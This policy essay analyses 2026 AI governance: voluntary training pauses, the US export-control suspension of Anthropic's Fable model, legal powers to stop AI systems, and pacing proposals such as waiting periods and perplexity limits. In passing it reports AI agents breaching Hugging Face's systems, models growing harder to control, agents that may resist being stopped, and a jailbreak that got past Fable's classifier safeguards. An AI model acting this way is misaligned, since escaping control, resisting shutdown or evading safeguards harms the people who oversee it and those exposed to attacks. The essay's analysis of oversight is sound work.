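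Anthropic had also disclosed the delay before Amodei's essay. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, ahead of its stock-market listing on 19 November, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. It listed this as a business risk. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented the delay to the public as an act of responsibility. Tech Trenches objects to this change of emphasis but accepts that there was a delay, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than the essay, though it doesn't establish the exact dates or support the claim that the extra time will make the model safe.

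Tech Trenches also finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising. Amodei's first essay on pacing came out ten days before Opus 5.5, and the second 11 days after the listing. But this proves little, because Anthropic had so many big events that autumn. Of the 91 days from September to November, 70 fell within 11 days of the Opus 5.5 release, the prospectus, the November releases or the listing, so an essay published on a random day would have had about a 77% chance of looking well timed.

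The share price doesn't settle the argument either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the second essay, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much. However, index funds had to buy the stock that day because a major index provider was adding it. Investors may also reasonably think that a stolen model or a bad accident would hurt Anthropic more than a six-week delay. In that case, the delay could be good for both safety and shareholders, and investors' approval wouldn't make it a sham.

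OpenAI's position is different because it put off its own listing until 2027, and its two training pauses followed security failures that it could hardly ignore. But it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, so it too had a reason to look responsible. A pause after an accident is also weaker evidence of a company's restraint than a pause that prevents one.

A pause can be useful whatever the motive, if the company learns something. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's September pause, because some of its results are public. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions and a public record of the flaw, so outsiders can confirm that the work found at least one real problem. The record doesn't show that OpenAI's systems are now secure,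 or that its agents are less inclined to break out of them.

Embedded evaluators could check much more. METR had people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but its published findings concerned how quickly AI was improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A company could make a delay checkable by giving an evaluator its planned start date in advance, along with records of what its chips are doing. The evaluator could then report whether training had stopped and how the computing power was used instead, without publishing trade secrets. OpenAI's figures on Astra show that a company can collect this kind of data.

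Staff at both companies told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public, according to Exame. Halting the training of still more advanced versions is also under discussion. Neither company has announced a general halt, and Anthropic points out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the danger.

Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would recognise that point. Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that self-regulation by big technology firms isn't enough. That argument applies equally to January 2027, when Anthropic will decide for itself whether it is ready to start.

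## Government powers to block or withdraw a model

A company that decides for itself when to stop can also choose to continue. A government can overrule it, but only if the law gives officials that power. In June 2026 the American government forced two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days. Congress had never passed a law for stopping AI models, so officials used an export law.

### From a voluntary order to a forced shutdown

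The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives nobody the power to halt a model. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing or approval before release. It also directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers.

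A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of cyber-defenders, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and diverted them to a weaker model.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter didn't explain the national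 security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that when Anthropic refused, they resorted to export controls to stop what amounted to a working cyberweapon.

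Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests of this claim. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried on that task could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's account is more detailed, and the government never published its evidence. But officials had some reason to worry. Only safeguards kept Fable's users from the abilities of Mythos, and somebody had just shown a gap in them. Nobody could know within a few days whether a more skilled attacker would find a bigger one.

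### Was it an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This kind of notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation.

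Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter applied to foreigners from every country, even though the military-intelligence rule covers only some countries. The letter also didn't explain how a foreign intelligence service would use the models.

A more basic problem is whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives an export at all. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees the model's answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests members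 thought existing law didn't cover it.

The government could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the same rules exempt ready-to-run software even though engineers can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, suggested that a dangerous answer might itself be controlled technology. This argument is better, but the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

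Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging a government agency. A challenger therefore has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the evidence was poor.

### How the suspension ended, and why GPT-5.6 was late

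The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, although it also wrongly flagged ordinary programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

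The shutdown ended through negotiation. The government had published no test that Fable needed to pass, so another company in the same position wouldn't know how to get its model back. According to Anthropic, researchers at the American testing institute examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes their view, it's hard to see why the old safeguards justified a global shutdown.

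OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next model affected. On 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that officials had asked for the limited release, and argues that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps good tools from users and cyber-defenders. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after more government testing and meetings.

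No order required the delay, and OpenAI called its situation voluntary (Fortune, 2026). A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) said the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a wide release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

The official was right about the executive order. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI received its request while its main rival's models were still under export controls, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

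### What *The Law of Stop* finds missing

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that these events expose a general gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again.

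Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" is part of the problem, because it makes stopping sound like an engineering task. He gives an example in which a working stop button that anyone was allowed to press wasn't enough. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button, and the man died ten days later.

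He therefore breaks a stop into four required parts: a technical way to interrupt the system, someone with authority to do it, evidence that justifies doing it, and a rule about whose knowledge counts. Anthropic could cut off access to Fable within hours, so the technical part was in place. The government and the company disagreed about the other three: who should have the last word, how dangerous a jailbreak had to be, and whose experts to believe.

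Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly had some practical way to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores but no clear authority to do so, while with vehicles, robots and AI agents they mostly lacked the technical means.

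These figures are rough, because the incidents come from a database of reported harms and language models make mistakes when classifying them. The 80% also includes harms that were over before anyone could have reacted. But distinguishing missing authority from missing means is useful to lawmakers, since giving officials a new power won't help with an agent that nobody can switch off.

An agent may run on several cloud services at once, use other companies' tools, and hold passwords that still work after its developer has cut it off. It may also resist being stopped. Hugging Face stopped the agents that broke into its systems in July, but it used its own defences and didn't know where the agents came from. Perez would require developers and others to keep a working way to interrupt an agent at every point where someone could halt it. He would also give public authorities an emergency power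 over the underlying infrastructure, and give regulators and independent evaluators a right to the evidence they need. He wants backup channels and plans for containing the damage in case a stop fails.

Legislators have given regulators such powers in other industries. American aviation law lets the regulator ground an aircraft model by emergency order, as it did with the Boeing 737 Max in 2019, but only after two crashes. Perez finds that existing institutions are fairly good at stopping a system once the harm is visible, and much worse when a catastrophe could unfold before officials have gathered the evidence.

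### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act comes closer to filling the gap. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks.

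The procedure gets tougher in steps:

1. Under Article 91 the Commission asks a provider for documents and other information.
2. If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt this.
3. Under Article 93 it can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

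A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which could be less than the company would lose by withdrawing its best model from Europe.

The Act specifies who may order a stop and provides for review, but its standard of proof is vaguer. The Commission needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can require a provider to reduce a risk. A restriction, withdrawal or recall has to be "necessary and appropriate", which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. Other parts of the Act are less complete. For example, it requires a stop button on high-risk AI systems, but Perez complains that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension or when operation may resume.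 Lawmakers have also postponed the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027.

The Commission's publicly known steps so far have been requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

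Starting with questions is reasonable for a new regulator, but the Commission may not have enough staff to go further. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission is also under political pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

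The EU's power is also limited because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model affects only its availability on the European market. The OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never on sale, so the EU would have had nothing to withdraw.

### American states and the White House accord

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have let the attorney general ask a court to halt a dangerous model. Before training began, developers of the most expensive models would have had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and every copy of the model under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones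 could be just as dangerous.

The laws that followed are milder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Perez notes that state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose things but don't give officials the power to interrupt a system. A draft federal bill described by the law firm Pillsbury would temporarily override some of these laws.

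In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the President on internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives the government no new power to stop a model, even if an auditor finds that the model is dangerous.

| Measure | Who may order a stop? | At which stage? | On what standard of proof? | Review and penalty |
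| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Nobody | Covers voluntary access before release | None | None |
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Whenever it treats access as an export | "Unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use, or technology essential to national security | Limited court review; fines, and prison for deliberate violations |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | While a model is on the EU market | "Necessary and appropriate" | EU courts; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
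| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A court, at the attorney general's request | Training and use | Violation that causes serious harm or an imminent threat | Ordinary appeals; up to 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody | Reports before release and after incidents | None for a stop | Courts; up to $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
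| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | Not specified | None | None |

The American government's strongest power therefore has the least clearly defined procedure. Kessler told Congress that other departments hadn't reviewed the June letter, and that the law didn't require them to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. When a Republican asked about rules, Kessler said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

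Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, shortly before the letter arrived. Anthropic would benefit from a law that also bound its competitors, but that doesn't make the proposal bad. In July members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and other bills would regulate models before release.

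### Can officials be trusted with the switch?

Political misuse is the most obvious danger, and Anthropic's case shows why. In February and March 2026, during a dispute over how the military could use its models, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk. It told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even for non-military work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying this "slim". Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation in August, writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal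 and baseless'* reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

That ruling concerned the blacklisting, not the export controls. But Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary who had imposed the blacklisting, publicly celebrated the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. These facts make the letter look like revenge, but they don't prove that it was. Within two weeks, the government also asked OpenAI to delay its own model, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking regardless of which company had built the model.

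Courts can correct an abuse, but they are slow. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the first measures against Anthropic, while the suspension of Fable lasted 18 days. A company with a model offline can't wait six months, so it has a strong incentive to accept whatever terms officials offer. Any law that allows an emergency stop therefore needs a review that finishes within days.

The chance of error is also high when officials have to act fast. The first section's stopping rule suggests a way to handle this. Suppose each day of suspension costs 1 and a stop would prevent damage of 500, so that a three-day stop is justified when the probability of harm is above 3/500. These numbers are invented, but they show how the standard should change with the length of the stop:

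| Length of stop | Probability of harm needed |
| --- | --- |
| 3 days | 0.6% |
| 18 days | 3.6% |
| 180 days | 36% |

A law could let officials order a three-day stop on weak evidence. The stop would end automatically unless they persuaded an independent body to extend it. This would limit political misuse, because officials couldn't keep a model offline for months without justifying it. The first day may disrupt users more than later days, because they have had no time to prepare, but the approach still works if officials keep short stops rare.

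Officials also need to ask how much of the danger a stop would remove. If Anthropic was right that rival models could do everything in the Amazon report, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to prevent the kind of hacking the report demonstrated. The stronger reason for the suspension was that the same technique might have unlocked more of Mythos's abilities, and government testers could have investigated that possibility before or during a short stop.

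Much of the harm from a sudden withdrawal falls on users. Fable had been out for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Losing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be much worse. The suspension also took Mythos away from people who were using it to defend important computer systems. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where operators must shut down equipment in the right order because an abrupt stop can cause the leak they are trying to prevent. Officials could similarly cut off new users and the riskiest functions first, and leave essential services running under supervision for as long as that is safe. In the June letter, they instead started with a near-total ban, and they added exceptions later.

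None of these powers works on weights that a developer has already released. Anthropic could switch Fable off because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If it had put the weights online, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using them. The Commission could order a provider to take down the official download page, but not to retrieve the copies. SB 1047's shutdown duty had the same limit. Export law also has an exception for widely disseminated software, so a developer that gives its model to everyone might escape a control that would bind a more careful company.

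Governments can still make released weights less useful. Large models need expensive hardware to run at scale, so an order to cloud companies could stop many of the biggest users from running one. Perez's emergency power over infrastructure would allow such an order. It wouldn't stop someone with their own chips, or a cloud company in a country that ignored the order. The last reliable chance to stop a dangerous model with downloadable weights is before its release, and American officials still have no dedicated legal power to block a release.

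## Proposals to slow development by common rules

When a government orders one company to withdraw a model, that company's competitors can carry on. Since 2023, researchers, AI company employees and later some of the companies' leaders have proposed rules that would slow all the leading developers together. Most recent proposals are for pacing, which means deliberately slowing development without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

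### Why one company's restraint may not spread

Suppose two AI companies each choose between slowing down and racing. The scores below are invented. Company A's score comes first, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each company prefers a joint slowdown, because a catastrophe becomes less likely and neither loses ground. But a company that slows alone gets 0, because it loses customers and still faces the risk from its rival's model. If *q* is the chance that B slows, A expects 4*q* from slowing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so slowing is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. Two companies that both want to slow down may therefore both race, because neither is confident enough that the other will slow.

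Verification can make A more confident that B will slow down. It also limits the damage from cheating, because A can speed up again as soon as it catches B. If early detection raises the score for slowing alone from 0 to 1 and cuts the score for racing alone from 3 to 2.5, A needs to be only 40% sure that B will slow down.

A law changes the scores directly. If a company that races always pays a fine worth 3 points, racing scores 0 or −1, so A should slow whatever B does. If regulators catch only half the violators, A should slow only if it thinks the chance that B will slow is above about 17%. A fine can also restrain a company that doesn't take the danger seriously. If A scored 5 from racing while B slowed, B's promise to slow would make racing more attractive to A, but a guaranteed fine of 3 would still deter it.

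The companies' leaders say they would like to slow down together. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Dario Amodei's September call for pacing. In October, Altman presented three proposals that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on a rule.

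### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, designed what amounts to a joint if-then commitment. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models that are already in use and holds back related research papers.
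3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach set safety thresholds.

Participants would also have to keep the weights of frontier models private, so that they could still restrict access.

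Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause:

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Likely weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A company that ignores the pressure gains ground |
| Agreement | It has promised the other developers | Rivals are agreeing to hold back products |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several companies' models, and all pause if any model fails | A company can leave the scheme |
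| Law | The law requires tests and pauses | Laws take time and stop at the border |

The first version barely changes the payoff table. The agreement and the auditor make each company more confident about the others, and the law changes the payoffs.

Alaga and Schuett leave two important terms undefined: what result counts as failing, and how alike two models must be to count as "similar". The second gap would have mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra and other models took up most of the freed computing power. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to find other uses for idle chips, as long as they don't work on similar models. OpenAI could have done what it did under a narrow definition of "similar", but under a broad one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all have had to stop much more.

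The scheme also gives companies a reason not to look for danger, because a failed test stops their own work. They may choose easy tests or run them late. To counter this, Alaga and Schuett suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, or an outside body that can read documents and interview staff. Conversely, a company that has fallen behind might welcome a failure, since it would also freeze the leaders' similar models.

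In an earlier survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is strong support for the general idea, but the experts didn't have to say how dangerous the capabilities would have to be, or whether a company should pause because of a rival's result.

### Amodei's essays and the employees' letter

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the United States regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would have to pass independent tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An agency or licensed private testers could run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei added that tougher measures might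 be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

In July employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling on governments to pace frontier development. Unlike a single company, governments can change the payoffs for every company at once. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, assessed the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would accelerate AI or how severe the risks would be.

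By September Amodei wanted to slow the technology itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

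1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with a way to verify compliance.

24 часа's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави* summarises the several levels of ambition he listed for the third step. Countries could ban clearly dangerous uses of AI, test models jointly before release, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, or slow development more broadly. He thought a broader slowdown was unlikely in the near future.

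Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This explains what the time would be for, but it doesn't show that a year or two would be enough.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) gives a short version of each:

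1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access.
4. A new frontier model has to wait before it may help build its successors.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

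Amodei's proposal would now let the government block internal training and use as well as releases, which is the biggest change since June. The June version might not have covered internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued.

The blogger thezvi supports risk assessments but thinks a determined company could probably game any assessment that a law specified. Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. Tests and audits could have the same weakness if nothing happens to a company that does badly. The power to block partly answers this objection, but somebody still has to decide which results justify using it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part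 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project concludes that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable for now because the science of assessing AI risk is so poor, but he would rather the government made them than the companies.

Lifland disagrees more strongly about how much delay is necessary. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If he is right, even well-written domestic rules would not be enough.

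### The waiting period

The fourth principle is the most specific. The proposed law would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend this period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei compares the compulsory wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports his reasoning that the wait limits the speed of the loop in which AI helps build better AI, and gives people time to test the new model and improve security before that model influences the next one.

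Lifland and his colleagues estimated how much extra time this would give, using two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The second delay is probably larger because the wait keeps slowing research after the first milestone, when AI does most of the research and using a two-month-old model is a bigger handicap.

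On the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but it suggests that a modest restriction on who does the research can matter more than a longer delay to a single training run.

Even the 90-day wait falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. To reach that, the agency would have to extend the wait a lot, or the fifth principle would have to provide most of the delay. Lifland would instead cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He prefers this to letting companies advance once they have shown that a model is safe, because he doesn't trust the assessments that approach relies on.

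The waiting period is fairly easy to check. An embedded evaluator could look up when training ended and which models the researchers used afterwards. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is harder to apply. A company could make ten small upgrades, none significant by itself, and use each one immediately. The exemption for safety work creates another gap, since a tool that finds errors in a training environment can make a model both safer and more capable. Regulators could close the first gap by measuring each upgrade against the last model to complete a full wait, but for the second they would have to judge what the work is for.

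The wait also ends automatically unless someone extends it. This protects companies from an indefinite ban, but it means the wait can end even if the tests have found nothing reassuring.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and what perplexity measures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of threshold on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Developers could therefore track progress by measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

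A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. For each token in the text, testers take the probability *p* that the model assigned to it, calculate −ln *p*, and average the results. This average is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. If a model assigned the right token a probability of 50% once and 25% once, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is 1.04. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, here about 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had 2.8 equally likely tokens to choose from.

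The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the scores that OpenAI published, which come from unseen parts of its own code. I have added the ordinary perplexities, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
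| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences look small, but Pachocki links them to large jumps in ability, and he doesn't know which abilities will come next. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that the last range is an extrapolation, not a proposed limit.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before passing it. One such achievement could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that the proposal is urgent because he expects AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027. The Straits Times'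 *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he didn't specify the first limit or say when it would start.

Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed a limit on AI capability that could be raised in steps. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want labs to agree on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. This is closer to Carlsmith's idea of a system that applies at every stage than to a single pause, but it still requires a way to measure the steps.

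Perplexity is a poor measure on its own because it covers only pretraining. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

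Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Suppose one model divides a text into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.8, and another divides the same text into 200 tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.0. The totals are identical (250 × 0.8 = 200 × 1.0), so the models predicted the text equally well. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which removes this problem by dividing the total by the length of the text.

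Microsoft has already shown that a direct comparison is possible. It tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, dividing the text the same way, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the companies would need a shared set of test data. Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

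A binding limit would also give companies near it a reason to want a worse test score, when they normally want a better one. They could leave out training data that resembles the test, or stop pretraining while perplexity is just above the limit and put more effort into later training. Pachocki acknowledges several of the metric's weaknesses, including that reasoning raises ability without lowering perplexity, so he would combine perplexity with other measures.

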